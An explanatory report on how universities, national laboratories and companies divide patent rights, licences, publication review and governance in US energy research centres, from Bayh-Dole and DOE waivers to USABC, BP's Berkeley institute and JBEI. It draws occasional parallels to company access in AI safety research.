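# Industry partnerships and intellectual property agreements in multi-institution energy research centres, and their lessons for public AI safety research

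## The law on who owns jointly funded research

Large energy research centres bring universities, national laboratories and companies together on one problem, such as better batteries or a secure supply of critical metals. In the United States, the Department of Energy pays for many of them, including its Energy Innovation Hubs, which it funds in five-year terms. A lead institution runs each hub with partners. The government owns the national laboratories, and contractors usually run them for the department. Before research starts, the members of a centre agree who will own the inventions, who may license others to use them and what stays confidential. Public research on the safety of artificial intelligence raises similar questions, because it depends on the very few companies that own the systems researchers need to study.

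A university chemist, a national laboratory scientist and an engineer at a large battery company might invent a new electrolyte together on a project that the Energy Department funds. Each of them has normally signed invention rights over to an employer. The university may keep its share of the patent, and so may the contractor that runs the laboratory, but the company's share goes to the government unless the department has waived its claim. Unless the owners agree otherwise, American patent law lets each of them use the invention, or license it non-exclusively (to any number of users), without asking the others or sharing the income. An exclusive licence, which goes to one party only, needs the consent of all the owners.

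Hardly anyone on the project would choose that result. OCED (2023), the department's Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, described the usual conflict in its guidance to project teams. Companies tend to bring most of the money, and in return they prefer irrevocable, royalty-free licences to whatever the team invents and as little licensing outside the team as possible. Universities tend to do more of the inventing and want to be free to license to anyone. The laboratory's contractor has a contractual duty to get technology into use, so it needs a licensee who will make the electrolyte. The company also worries about the inventions and know-how it owned before it joined.

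### Who gets title

Before 1980 the government generally kept title (legal ownership) to inventions it funded. The Bayh-Dole Act of that year let universities, other non-profit organisations and small firms keep it instead. The Department of Energy's *37 CFR 401.14 DOE Modified Patent Rights Clause*, the standard wording for awards to these recipients, sets deadlines for doing so. A university has two months to disclose an invention to the department after the inventor reports it internally. It then has two years to decide whether to take title, and generally one more year to file for a patent. If it misses a deadline, the department can demand the title.

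Many recipients decline title to their inventions. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, covers inventions that recipients disclosed to 30 agencies in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Recipients took title to about 56 percent, declined 21 percent and were still deciding on 18 percent. The rest were unpatented research tools or biological materials. Low commercial potential was the reason for 72 percent of the refusals.

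The federal terms cover any "subject invention", meaning one that a recipient either conceived or "first actually reduced to practice" during the funded work. So if the battery company's engineer had sketched the electrolyte two years before the project but first made it work during the project, the terms would cover it. A company therefore has good reason to consider which of its untested ideas it brings to a project.

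For large companies, a 1974 statute on non-nuclear energy research gives the Energy Department title to their inventions unless it waives the claim. President Reagan's Executive Order 12591 extended the Bayh-Dole policy to large firms in 1987, but only as far as existing law permitted, so the 1974 statute still applies. Large firms therefore need a waiver to keep title, which the department grants either to one company or to a whole class of them.

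The Department of Energy's *Class Waiver of Patent Rights to Inventions* applies to fossil-energy awards from fiscal year 2022 onward. A domestic large company qualifies automatically if it accepts the terms and pays at least 20 percent of the cost of its research and development work, or 50 percent for a demonstration. The department reasoned that a firm without patent protection is less likely to spend its own money on bringing a risky product to market. It had granted individual waivers to at least 47 large companies under fossil-energy agreements in fiscal years 2012 to 2014 and refused none. In that programme, at least, the government has used its claim to title more to negotiate terms than to keep ownership. A company can still lose every right to an invention, including the right to keep using it, if it breaks the manufacturing clause or fails to report on its use of the invention.

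Bayh-Dole governs the laboratory's share, though the Department of Energy has some influence over licensing. IPWatchdog's *The Department of Energy's Technology Giveaway* (2025), a hostile commentary, quotes a policy of the department's nuclear energy office. Under the policy, laboratory contractors may generally take title and grant licences, but exclusive licences to technology the office has funded are reserved for "extraordinary circumstances", and the office expects contractors to consult its leadership first. A contractor that owns a technology can therefore have less freedom to license it than a company negotiating for a licence might assume.

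### What the government keeps

When a recipient takes title to an invention, the government receives a free, non-exclusive and irrevocable licence to use it "for or on behalf of the United States". A federal agency or a contractor working for one may therefore use the electrolyte without paying, but the licence does not cover a rival battery maker selling to the public.

For that rival the relevant power is the march-in right, under which the funding agency can require the owner or its exclusive licensee to license someone else on reasonable terms. If the owner refuses, the agency can grant the licence itself. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026) lists the four grounds:

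- The owner is not taking effective steps to bring the invention into practical use.
- A health or safety need is going unmet.
- The owner is not meeting federal requirements for public use.
- An exclusive licensee has broken its promise to manufacture in the United States, or never gave one.

Agencies have received about a dozen petitions to march in since 1980, most of them about the price of drugs or other medical technologies, and have rejected them all. In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published draft guidance under which a high price could count toward the first two grounds. Two years later the institute had no timetable for finishing the guidance. The American Institute of Physics reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick moved to use the power against Harvard University's patents in August 2025. GAO still counted no completed use in February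 2026, and no court has ever had to interpret the right. Several people GAO's auditors interviewed valued the right as leverage, which seems to be how it has served so far.

Bayh-Dole remains law, but its defenders seem worried. In summer 2026 the Bayh-Dole Coalition used *The Bayh-Dole Bulletin* to object to a White House science office paper that it said would shift grants from universities to individual scientists. In *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, Allen (2026) attacked proposals to manage federal research like a government venture fund.

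### The US-manufacturing condition

Bayh-Dole has always included a narrow preference for American industry. It applies only to companies with exclusive licences, and only for products they use or sell in the United States. It would not apply if a university licensed the electrolyte non-exclusively to a manufacturer abroad.

The Department of Energy had for decades used its patent waivers to ask more than this of large companies, and from 2013 it extended the stricter terms to universities and small firms in certain fields. In June 2021 it extended them to all its science and energy programmes, including the contracts for running the national laboratories. The Act allows an agency to alter the standard patent rights in "exceptional circumstances", and the department declared that the loss of American manufacturing and the need for secure supply chains qualified (Department of Energy, 2021).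 It may leave the stricter terms out of particular agreements, for instance in basic science.

The condition requires products that embody the invention, or are made using it, to be "manufactured substantially in the United States" unless the owner can show that this is not commercially feasible. Every licensee must accept the same duty. If the owner breaches it, the department can take title to the invention. An owner can ask the department to waive or modify the condition, and the department weighs what the owner offers the American economy in exchange, such as investment in a domestic plant.

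The policy took effect on 1 October 2021, AIP reported. One provision caused particular trouble. If a company holding rights to an invention changed hands, those rights were suspended until the Department of Energy approved the change in writing, which was unwelcome to start-ups that hoped to be bought. The department's letter *Updates and Clarifications Regarding Certain U.S. Manufacturing Requirements in DOE Funding Agreements* (2022) replaced approval with a duty to notify the department within six months. In the same letter, the department denied that universities needed permission for their licences, a belief that had persisted despite an earlier denial. It justified the policy on the grounds that, after forty years of federal spending on solar power and energy storage, the United States accounted for about 1 percent of world solar-panel shipments and 8 percent of production of lithium-ion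 cells for electric vehicles.

The condition appears still to hold in late 2026. The 2021 decision is first in the current list on the Department of Energy's *Determination of Exceptional Circumstances (DECs)* page, and federal auditors were treating the clause as binding in mid-2026. However, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026) raises doubt about how well compliance is checked. The auditors examined 20 awards from ARPA-E, the department's agency for high-risk energy research. For nine of them, the agency either had made no site visit or could not document one. ARPA-E also relied on recipients' own reports of where they manufactured, without verifying them. The auditors chose the sample by judgement, so the proportions cannot be reliably applied to other awards, and they found no hidden inventions. But most manufacturing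 starts after an award has closed, when site visits have stopped and the officials who knew the project may have left.

### Two ways for a company to work with a national laboratory

The battery company can sign a contract with the laboratory alone instead of joining a large centre. These contracts come in two main kinds.

Congress made technology transfer a task of the federal laboratories in the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980. The legislative history in the U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements* (1994) traces the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, to an amendment of October 1986. That amendment let government-operated laboratories sign these agreements, and in 1989 Congress extended the power to contractor-operated ones, which include nearly all of the Energy Department's.

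A CRADA is for joint work. The two sides may share the cost or the company may pay all of it, but federal money never passes to the company. The department's Berkeley Lab requires the partner to contribute research as well as money, and to document that research. Each side generally owns what its own people invent. According to Argonne National Laboratory, the company also gets an option on the laboratory's inventions, which is a right to negotiate a licence before others for a limited time. The option usually leads to an exclusive, royalty-bearing licence in an agreed field of use. For example, the battery company might get exclusive rights to use the electrolyte in cars, while the laboratory could still license it to someone else for storing power on the grid.

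Under the statute, the laboratory must not disclose trade secrets that the company brings with it. The government can also withhold commercially sensitive results of the joint work, but only for a limited period, since public money may have helped to produce them. PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3710a*, a summary of the statute, gives the maximum as five years, or 30 in special cases such as certain nuclear information. The parties can agree on less than five years. When one side wants to publish, it typically gives the other 30 days to review the text.

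A Strategic Partnership Project, which the department used to call Work for Others, is closer to hiring the laboratory. According to *Partnering & Funding Mechanisms*, a guide from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the outside sponsor pays a fee for a defined set of tasks. Inventions typically go to the sponsor if it is an American entity paying with private money, so it doesn't need an option. The sponsor can usually also mark the resulting data as proprietary, and the five-year limit doesn't apply because it comes from the CRADA statute.

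In return for that control, the sponsor pays the full cost of the work, much of it in advance. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) has asked for 90 days' funding up front, and Livermore reported a recent cut in the requirement from 90 days to 60. A laboratory also may not compete with private industry, so the work has to draw on facilities, equipment or staff particular to that laboratory, as INL notes in its partnering guide. This contract is better for a company that mainly wants secrecy and ownership. A CRADA makes more sense when the company also wants the laboratory's scientists to contribute their own ideas, and perhaps some federal money.

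### The IP management plan

The members of a centre sign an intellectual property (IP) management plan among themselves, because neither contract settles how a dozen universities, laboratories and companies should deal with one another. The plan cannot override the federal terms, but it can change nearly everything else about the default, and the later battery hub used its plan to pool its members' patents.

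The Department of Energy's *Model Intellectual Property Management Plan* offers ready-made clauses, but the department neither requires nor encourages teams to adopt them. Its guidance documents describe the options but leave teams to choose. The 2023 text from its Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations (OCED) closely follows *Intellectual Property Management* (2015), from its renewable-energy office (EERE), so the advice changed little in eight years.

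A company will first look at how the plan treats background IP, meaning the inventions, software and know-how that a member owned before joining or made with other money. OCED allows a plan to give other members no rights to background IP if the plan states this explicitly. Otherwise the owner may have to identify the relevant background, license it for the project's research, or license it so that others can sell what the project invents. The commercial licence matters most. Suppose the new electrolyte works only with an additive that the company patented years ago. The university could own its share of the electrolyte and still have nothing it could license to a manufacturer without the company's consent. The model plan does little to prevent this. It lets members use one another's background data for "the sole purpose of carrying out Award Work", but grants no licence to background patents.

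Foreground IP is what the centre's funded work produces, including inventions, software and data. Under the model plan, each member owns what its own employees develop, and members who develop something together own it jointly. Joint owners apply for the patent together and split the costs and income of licensing equally, whatever each contributed. The equal split overrides the legal default that a co-owner can keep all the income from its own licences. It does not settle who negotiates with a prospective licensee, so co-owners often sign an inter-institutional agreement that lets one institution license on behalf of all.

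Then comes access for the members who did not make the invention. OCED sets out four approaches:

- Every member receives an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to all foreground IP.
- Every member may obtain a licence, on terms that depend on how much it has paid in dues or other support.
- Every member receives a limited licence, for research only, for example, and an option on a broader one, again depending on its support.
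- Membership brings no rights, and anyone who wants a licence negotiates with the owner.

The first is close to what companies ask for and the last to what universities ask for. The two in the middle let members buy more or less access. A plan may also limit licences to members, as a reason to join. In that case, OCED suggests making the technology available to outsiders if a licensee misses agreed commercial milestones. The model plan also requires every licence to preserve the owner's right to let educational institutions use the invention free of charge for research and teaching, subject to confidentiality. That wording does not cover research institutes that are not educational institutions.

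A team can put its rules for confidential information in the plan or in a separate non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The guidance advises stating how members identify confidential material, what they may do with it, and whether they must keep it confidential after they leave. It also advises settling whether a departing member keeps its licences. An existing member may object to admitting a direct competitor if the plan requires members to share with each other.

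"Rapid dissemination of scientific data for the public good" is one of the model plan's stated objectives, but the plan has no publication clause. OCED recommends a review before publication to catch problems such as the accidental release of proprietary information. EERE adds that a plan should specify any duty to publish in a public database or under an open licence. Neither office proposes a time limit for the review or says who decides if a reviewer objects. For research on an electrolyte, this omission may delay publication by a few months while a patent application is filed. It would do more harm if the purpose of the research was to uncover unwelcome findings.

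Disputes go first to officers whom the members have named in advance, then to mediation. If mediation fails within 30 days of a written demand, the case goes to binding arbitration by the American Arbitration Association under the model plan, whereas OCED prefers a sequence that can end in court. The choice affects both cost and whether the public can see the outcome. If the university and the company disagreed about whether the old additive patent covered the new electrolyte, there would normally be a public record of the ruling only if a court made it.

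## Company-led consortia and company-funded university institutes, 1991 to 2010

Companies had been negotiating their own terms with laboratories and universities for decades before the Energy Department published its guidance on IP management plans in 2015 and 2023. In many of those agreements, the companies chose what to study or had first claim on the results.

### Carmakers as customers

General Motors, Ford and Chrysler formed the United States Advanced Battery Consortium (USABC) in 1991 to share the cost of developing batteries for electric vehicles. Battery companies do the development. The carmakers publish performance requirements, invite proposals and oversee the contracts, and the Energy Department supplies most of the money the consortium awards.

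A committee with one manager from each carmaker decides which projects to fund, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Technology Transition Case Study*. A department official joins its meetings and can veto federal money for a project, a power the department has used. About 20 to 30 specialists from the carmakers, the department and the national laboratories write the calls for proposals and review the work. Laboratory researchers stay out of meetings on topics they are working on, to avoid a conflict of interest with the battery company.

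The battery company pays at least half the cost of its project and keeps the inventions, subject to the government's march-in right. The carmakers contribute staff time. They can accept these terms because they buy batteries rather than make them. If a battery company invents a better electrolyte, Ford doesn't need the patent as long as it can buy the cells. The battery company can show its results to three large potential customers without helping a competitor.

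The department gives this as the reason IP disputes have been rare. It also says that a funder can seldom prove that a product on the market came from research it paid for, which suggests that disputes may be rare partly because some claims were too hard to pursue.

In return, USABC's *Subrecipient Agreement Terms and Conditions*, a draft contract for projects under a federal award that began in January 2025, requires the battery company to offer products based on its new inventions to the carmakers first. For five years, the company must also charge them less than its other customers. Anyone who licenses the inventions takes on the same duties.

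The carmakers receive a free, permanent licence to the inventions only if the consortium pays part of the battery company's share of the cost. The licence also covers the carmakers' "commercialization partners", so a carmaker could apparently have another battery firm make the cells. A start-up that cannot afford its full share could lose much of the value of its invention this way.

Confidentiality is stricter than in most university research. The consortium keeps a battery company's information confidential for five years after a project ends, and the public cannot obtain it through a freedom-of-information request while it has protected status. The battery company needs the consortium's written approval before it publishes anything, although the consortium may not withhold approval unreasonably. These restrictions may not bother a company that plans to sell its results, but a university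 would have more to lose from them.

Before the consortium signs a full development contract with a company, it tests what the company can already do. Every developer then uses the same published test procedures and cost model, and sends prototypes to national laboratories for independent tests. The department reported that many battery companies claimed to be vastly better than their competitors, and that common tests made it possible to check these claims. The carmakers had good reason to want accurate results, because they might buy the batteries. In AI safety testing, the company that grants access is usually the one whose product is being tested, so it has less reason to welcome unfavourable results.

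Several products came out of this work. LG Chem developed the battery cell for the Chevrolet Volt with the consortium's support. Another developer licensed its nickel-metal-hydride technology to companies that supplied batteries for Ford and Toyota hybrids, and passed a small fraction of the licence fees back to the department and the consortium. The case study also cites an analysis by the research institute RTI International, which attributed the sale of 2.4 million electric and hybrid vehicles between 1999 and 2012 to $971 million of federal battery research. Only $315 million of that money went through the consortium, so the sales figure is weak evidence of the consortium's own contribution.

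The department's main regret was the fixed cost share, under which companies paid half. This suited companies improving a battery that already worked in consumer electronics, but the department thought established firms might hesitate to pay as much for riskier work, such as silicon anodes. It suggested a sliding scale instead.

### Consortia of competitors

Competing engine makers cannot easily copy the carmakers' arrangement. If Cummins and Caterpillar jointly funded an invention, each would worry about what the other did with it. The Combustion Research Facility at Sandia National Laboratories set up the Advanced Engine Combustion Consortium in 2003. The consortium avoids this problem by keeping inventions out of the joint work.

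Its members include 11 vehicle and engine makers, five energy companies and six national laboratories. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Public-Private Consortia and Technology Transition Case Studies* (2015) describes a simple memorandum of understanding. Each signatory has one vote, and a new member needs every existing member's approval. Universities also take part, though the department's accounts differ on whether they sign the memorandum.

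The members share only "pre-competitive" research, such as how soot forms inside a diesel engine, which all of them can use before any of them has a product to protect. The laboratories present their latest results at two meetings a year, and the companies explain what they need to know next. A company that wants to develop an invention does so outside the memorandum, often through a CRADA or a Strategic Partnership Project with its own IP terms. The Sandia facility has produced fewer patents than similar organisations, and prefers to provide its findings as computer models that companies can build on privately.

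Cummins shows how a company can benefit from this. In 1993 it began a CRADA with Sandia and two other laboratories, and General Motors, Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel joined later. The researchers used lasers to watch fuel burn inside a working engine, and their results changed the accepted explanation of diesel combustion. Engine makers then improved their own confidential models. In 2007 Cummins released a diesel engine designed entirely by computer, which cut development time and cost by about 10 percent.

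A study funded by the U.S. Department of Energy estimated the economic and health benefits of two of the facility's research areas at $70.2 billion from 1995 to 2007. The department's comparison tables list savings of over $70 billion as the consortium's impact, but most of that period was before the consortium existed, so the figure is better evidence for the facility's open science than for the memorandum.

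The world's large chipmakers also compete, but their consortium, SEMATECH, wanted intellectual property rights it could use. Its core members were Intel, Samsung, TSMC, GlobalFoundries and IBM, each with one seat on the board. For about 15 years, SEMATECH paid Berkeley Lab for research through Strategic Partnership Projects. In return, it could request an exclusive licence, with the right to sublicense, to the laboratory's inventions for use in extreme ultraviolet lithography, a method of printing very fine patterns on chips.

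The laboratory could still license the same inventions for other uses. Because SEMATECH could sublicense, its members would not have to bid against each other for an invention, but a chipmaker outside the consortium would have to ask its competitors for a sublicence.

### Stanford's climate and energy project

Companies that fund a university institute work with researchers who expect to choose their own questions and publish the answers. In December 2002 ExxonMobil, General Electric, Toyota and the oilfield-services company Schlumberger launched the Global Climate and Energy Project at Stanford University, with a commitment of $225 million. The project was set up to do fundamental research on energy technologies that would emit much less greenhouse gas.

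Stanford made the contract public after pressure on campus, a step private universities seldom take. Washburn examined it and nine others in *Big Oil Goes to College* (2010). Stanford had considerable influence over the overall research agenda, but the sponsors held all the votes on the management committee and decided whether independent experts would review research proposals. Stanford replied that it did use peer review and had posted the procedure online, though the contract did not oblige the sponsors to continue it.

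Researchers had to give the sponsors 60 days to look for patentable material before publishing, and the contract set no limit on further delay. The sponsors had an exclusive claim on commercial use of the results for five years. According to the Center for American Progress, the think tank that published Washburn's report, Stanford and the sponsors removed this exclusivity in 2008. The new contract made it much easier to license inventions non-exclusively and share results with other academics. All four companies stayed on, and the project's extended term ran to 2012. Exclusive rights can't have been essential to them by then, perhaps because the research was so far from the market.

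The sponsors also got some publicity. An advertisement on the opinion pages of the *New York Times* carried Stanford's official seal and the signature of the project's director. Many faculty members and students were angry because they thought it implied that the evidence on climate change was still inconclusive.

### BP's institute at Berkeley

The Energy Biosciences Institute was larger and closer to BP's business. BP invited five university groups to compete for $500 million over ten years, mainly for research on turning plants into fuel. The University of California at Berkeley won with two partners, the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and Berkeley Lab. They signed the contract on 14 November 2007.

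It divided the institute into an open part and a closed part. At least $35 million of the $50 million a year had to go to open research, which academics could publish, according to a news story republished by Oil Watchdog (2007). BP could rent space for up to 50 of its employees in the same buildings as the university laboratories and keep their work secret. By 2010 it had 16 people in a closed suite in the main building at Berkeley. BP owned any results from the closed part, even if an academic had helped produce them.

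The terms for inventions on the open side were more balanced:

- BP automatically received a non-exclusive licence to any invention that the academic partners made, alone or jointly.
- It had up to 180 days to decide whether to negotiate an exclusive licence. Royalties could not normally exceed $100,000 a year for each invention.
- If BP passed up the exclusive licence, the academic partners could license the invention non-exclusively to anyone, including BP's competitors. They could not give an exclusive licence to another energy or petrochemical company.
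- The academic partners and other non-profit institutions could still use the inventions for research and teaching.

Blumenstyk (2007), in *Berkeley’s Pact With BP for Research Institute Gives Company Favorable Terms*, wrote that some of these terms looked unusual for a deal between a university and a company. The royalty cap is the obvious example. Sean O'Connor, a law professor who advised Washburn, was less troubled by the cap. Few University of California inventions earn $100,000 a year, so the cap might mostly save the two sides from haggling.

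The terms on background IP gave BP more than many universities would like. BP got a free, non-exclusive licence to earlier inventions by the institute's researchers if it needed them to use the institute's results, unless someone else already held full rights. Taxpayers may well have funded some of those inventions. A committee of four Berkeley professors who reviewed the negotiations said that they and the administration would have preferred to leave background IP to later licensing talks.

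BP also obtained an Energy Department waiver that let it make some products abroad for sale in the United States, even if they used Berkeley Lab inventions. Such waivers were fairly common at the time. The department tightened its manufacturing rules in 2021.

Before publishing, researchers on the open side had to give BP 30 days to find and remove its confidential information. BP could ask for another 60 days to file a patent application. The 90-day total exceeded the 60 days that the National Institutes of Health considered sufficient, but it was a fixed limit, which the Stanford contract lacked.

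### The argument over control

The fiercest argument at Berkeley was about who would run the institute. In the proposal that won BP's competition, the academic partners had three of the five seats on the governing board. In the final contract they had four of eight, and BP had the other four. Since every decision needed a majority, either side could block any project. BP's representative also had to approve each project before it received money.

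Berkeley spokesman Robert Sanders defended the change in a report carried by Oil Watchdog (2007). He said BP was providing half a billion dollars and felt it needed "a measure of control". A separate executive committee, with more academics than BP representatives, would choose which projects to recommend. The board had no say over BP's own secret research.

Graham Fleming, Berkeley's vice chancellor for research, later argued that equal seats encouraged the two sides to cooperate and still prevented BP from vetoing research decisions. His claim about the veto is hard to reconcile with the contract, which said that a project would be rejected if the vote was tied. The academic partners had the same veto, but using it would have meant opposing their only sponsor. Even Dan Kammen, an energy professor who had helped write the original proposal and had been impressed with BP until then, said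 the change didn't look like an improvement.

The contract did give the academics some protection. BP could not withdraw in the first three years unless its partners broke their obligations, while the academic partners had the right to end the agreement if they were dissatisfied. O'Connor noted that most of the other contracts in Washburn's review gave universities no such right.

In 2007, more than 130 Berkeley professors signed a petition asking whether the faculty senate had been properly consulted. They worried about BP's influence over research and hiring, about what would happen to colleagues whose findings might hurt the company, and about students who might do work they couldn't publish. In response, the administration gave faculty a larger role in the final negotiations. BP then revealed that it had non-compete agreements with other institutions on related biofuel research. A committee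 of four professors feared that these agreements might restrict the institute's basic science.

The closed laboratories drew a separate objection from the Foundation for Taxpayer and Consumer Rights, a campaign group, which accused the university of "allowing secret corporate research on campus". Berkeley bans classified research on campus, and its policy is to reject funding that limits the freedom to publish. The administration replied that the ban covered only work by the university's own faculty, students and staff, and that BP's employees were tenants. Fleming thought having company scientists next door was valuable because it helped turn discoveries into products.

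Both positions make some sense. Keeping BP's secret work in separate rooms protected the academics' right to publish better than mixing it with their work would have. But the value Fleming saw in the arrangement came from academics and BP staff talking to each other, and BP owned whatever they invented together in BP's rooms.

### Washburn's review of ten contracts

Jennifer Washburn, a journalist and former visiting fellow at the Center for American Progress, examined whether Berkeley's contract was typical. She identified more than 55 agreements between large energy companies and American universities over about a decade and studied ten of them, together worth $833 million. She got most of the contracts through public-records requests, and universities resisted some of those requests. Her sample therefore largely reflects which contracts she could obtain, so we can't use it to estimate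 how common any term was nationally.

Washburn put 17 questions to each contract, based on standards that a faculty committee at Cornell University had drawn up for large corporate partnerships. A lawyer, Jeremiah Miller, did the main analysis and O'Connor checked it. They also scored some terms from 1 to 10, which Washburn acknowledged was subjective. Her main findings were:

- In nine contracts the university lacked a majority on the main governing body, and in four the companies had full control of it.
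- None required independent peer review of research proposals.
- Nine affirmed the university's right to publish, but all ten allowed delays of more than 60 days. One Chevron contract allowed a year, even for student theses.
- Seven gave the sponsors strong exclusive rights to the results.
- At least four extended the sponsor's rights to background IP.
- Nine made no provision for managing financial conflicts of interest.

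Her summary sometimes goes beyond the evidence. It says that eight contracts let the sponsors "fully control" the choice of research projects, but her detailed findings support only the weaker claim that the university did not keep majority control in eight cases. At Berkeley, BP had a serious power to block projects but couldn't force one through.

Universities objected as soon as the report appeared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Group challenges independence of research contracts* (2010). Seven of the ten had sent Washburn comments before publication. Many administrators complained that she had read the contracts without considering the campus rules and customs that also govern research, and that she had given too little weight to the public benefit of bringing private money and expertise into clean energy.

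Fleming called this a "fundamental methodological flaw". He said the University of California already had strict conflict-of-interest rules that applied to every research contract. The institute also sent proposals to outside reviewers, although the contract didn't require it. Washburn's lawyers answered that the contract was, by its own terms, the entire agreement between the parties, and that the institute could drop a voluntary practice at any time.

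The lawyers said they had analysed what the contracts would permit. The counts are therefore good evidence of what a sponsor could do if the relationship deteriorated, but poor evidence of what sponsors actually did. A university that trusts its sponsor may not care much about the difference until the research begins to threaten the sponsor's business, when it would be too late to negotiate better terms.

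Washburn did look at how conflicts of interest were handled in practice. In September 2010, ten of the 11 academics on the institute's executive committee led BP-funded projects while helping to decide who else would get BP's money. Fleming replied that members left the room when the committee discussed their own proposals. That stops them from voting for themselves, but it doesn't make them neutral about proposals competing for the same funds. An academic majority is not enough to make a committee independent if the sponsor also funds nearly all the academics on it.

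BP's institute was still growing in 2010, with a new building due in 2013 and more BP employees expected. BP had already left another partnership, a biofuel project at Arizona State University, in October 2009 after two years, because the work no longer suited its plans. The university and its state backers had paid about half the cost, and their research later received a $5.2 million federal grant.

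Berkeley's institute lost one of its first leaders before BP signed the final contract. Jay Keasling, a Berkeley scientist with a financial stake in the biofuels industry, left in June 2007 to run the new Joint BioEnergy Institute, which the Energy Department was funding with a $125 million grant.

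## Paid membership at the bioenergy and critical-materials centres, from 2007

Keasling's new centre, the Joint BioEnergy Institute (JBEI), ran mainly on federal money, so no company had the power over it that BP had over Berkeley's other institute. The Energy Department gave it $25 million a year to find ways of turning the inedible parts of plants into substitutes for petrol, diesel and jet fuel. JBEI still wanted companies to use its inventions, and at first it tried to attract them by selling memberships. Six years later the department's new Critical Materials Institute did the same, but neither centre kept its original scheme for long.

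### Three tiers of membership

JBEI's founders were Berkeley Lab, two other national laboratories (Sandia and Lawrence Livermore), the Berkeley and Davis campuses of the University of California, and the Carnegie Institution, a private research organisation. While writing their proposal, they talked to a large American company that wanted a share of the federal money. They decided to leave companies out until after the award because the advanced biofuels industry hardly existed yet and they wanted to stay free to work with whichever firms emerged. In a case study that JBEI prepared for the U.S. Department of Energy in 2015, its managers still thought this was the right decision.

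This meant that no company sat on the board, which approved the budget and appointed the chief executive. Each founding institution had one seat. Companies could instead buy into one of three tiers:

- Supporting partners sponsored a small project, for at least $20,000, or $10,000 if they were small businesses or non-profits. They mostly got public recognition in return.
- Topical partners paid for research on one focused subject, usually under a CRADA.
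- Strategic partners paid for more than one significant project, also under CRADAs.

The upper two tiers had no set price. Their members received a seat on an industry advisory committee, chances to meet graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and advance notice of new inventions.

JBEI had copied the scheme from similar university programmes without asking companies what they wanted. The scheme attracted some interest in the early years, when JBEI had few inventions or publications to show. But conversations with companies kept returning to possible joint research, and JBEI dropped the tiers after about two years. Its managers concluded that the privileges were "icing on the cake". From then on, they asked each company what it needed and looked for JBEI researchers who could help.

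Companies with large projects could still join the advisory committee and hear about inventions early. This gave them some time to study an invention but no claim to it, because JBEI had to advertise every invention publicly before licensing it, under a federal principle called fairness of opportunity. A company that wanted a claim had to pay for an option.

### One signature for seven institutions

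JBEI had seven member institutions after Pacific Northwest, another national laboratory, joined in 2012. Under their inter-institutional agreement, each institution owned what its employees invented, as in the department's model plan, but Berkeley Lab alone filed the patents, negotiated the licences and signed the research contracts. The only exception was that Sandia had to sign some NDAs.

JBEI could pay up to half the cost of a patent. A committee of its senior managers met about every two months to hear inventors present their work and decide which patents to support. Member institutions could also pay towards patents on their own employees' inventions and receive a corresponding share of the royalties.

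If a licence earns $1 million, Berkeley Lab keeps 15 percent, or $150,000, for administration, which leaves $850,000 net, assuming no other deductions. The inventors share 35 percent of the net, or $297,500, whatever their employers' usual royalty policies. This rule removed an obvious source of resentment between co-inventors from different institutions.

The remaining $552,500 is harder to divide. If JBEI helped to pay for the patent and the invention falls within its "core" research areas, JBEI receives 60 percent of the royalties once they exceed $200,000 net per licence. The published summary does not make clear whether the 60 percent applies to all the royalties or only to the amount above $200,000, or whether the inventors' share comes off first. The reading least favourable to JBEI gives it 60 percent of the amount by which the $552,500 exceeds the threshold, which is $211,500, and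 leaves $341,000 for the institutions that own the invention. If JBEI gets 60 percent of the whole $850,000, it receives $510,000 and the owners receive $42,500. Patent costs might reduce all these amounts. A new centre that copies the formula should include a worked example in the agreement.

JBEI also needed staff to run the agreement. It began with a half-time business development manager, while Berkeley Lab's licensing staff handled the patents and licences. The two jobs overlapped, so in 2012 JBEI combined them under one director of commercialisation, who was responsible for each company from the first meeting to the signed licence. Managers also checked every planned publication and talk for unreported inventions, so that JBEI could apply for a patent before the work became public.

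### Advice without an NDA

JBEI's industry advisory committee met once a year. Its members at various times included DuPont, General Motors, Monsanto and BP. JBEI did not ask members to sign a non-disclosure agreement for these meetings. Its researchers filed any important patent applications beforehand, then presented their work and asked what problems the industry was having.

In 2014 JBEI moved the committee's meeting to its annual staff retreat. Members could attend the committee's sessions without an NDA but had to sign one to attend the rest of the retreat, and only about half did. Some of the others may not have wanted to stay longer. Even so, JBEI advised other centres to hold advisory meetings without NDAs. It also recommended giving members one-year terms and making clear to companies that their job was to add a commercial perspective, not to review the research.

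### What companies paid for

By 2015 JBEI had signed 13 CRADAs and 10 Strategic Partnership Projects with companies, which together brought in $4.85 million. Over the same period the Energy Department gave JBEI well over $150 million, so companies added less than 3 percent to its federal funding. Four of the CRADAs were with firms using federal small-business research grants, so some of the company money may also have been public.

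In nine of the 13 CRADAs, the company had at some point taken a paid option on inventions that JBEI already owned. JBEI could charge for access to its existing patents because it didn't depend on any one company's money. BP, by contrast, had obtained a free licence to earlier inventions by researchers at its institute.

The CRADAs produced few new inventions. JBEI's summary gives a total of eight, though its list adds up to seven, and all of those came from projects with two companies. The Strategic Partnership Projects led to no patentable inventions, but three of them produced software for Boeing, General Motors and the Norwegian oil company Statoil, based on JBEI's computer model of biofuel refinery costs.

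Most of JBEI's inventions came from its federally funded research. From late 2007 to 2015, its researchers reported 192 inventions, and JBEI filed 99 patent applications and signed 23 licence or option agreements. Its work also led to four start-ups. JBEI encouraged start-ups by keeping related inventions together instead of licensing them one at a time. Each year, business and science students at Berkeley wrote a plan for bringing the most promising inventions to market.

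JBEI calculated that it produced at least as many invention reports, licences and new companies per dollar of funding as the top three American universities. These figures show that companies were interested in its work, but they are weak evidence that the work was being used to make fuel. In 2015 most of the industry was still building or improving its first plants for making ethanol from plant waste, and JBEI expected that no one would adopt its work on new crops for another 10 to 15 years.

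### The partnership with Total

The French energy company Total was JBEI's most committed customer, signing four of the 13 CRADAs. One was to find uses for lignin, a woody material that biofuel plants usually throw away, and another was on molecular pumps that could remove toxic products from microbes.

Before starting the first project, the two sides agreed on terms that would also cover later ones. They signed a master NDA, a plan for managing Total's staff at JBEI, a charter for a joint steering committee, and agreements on Total's options. The first CRADA took many months to complete. After that, they could add projects quickly because they only had to agree on the research.

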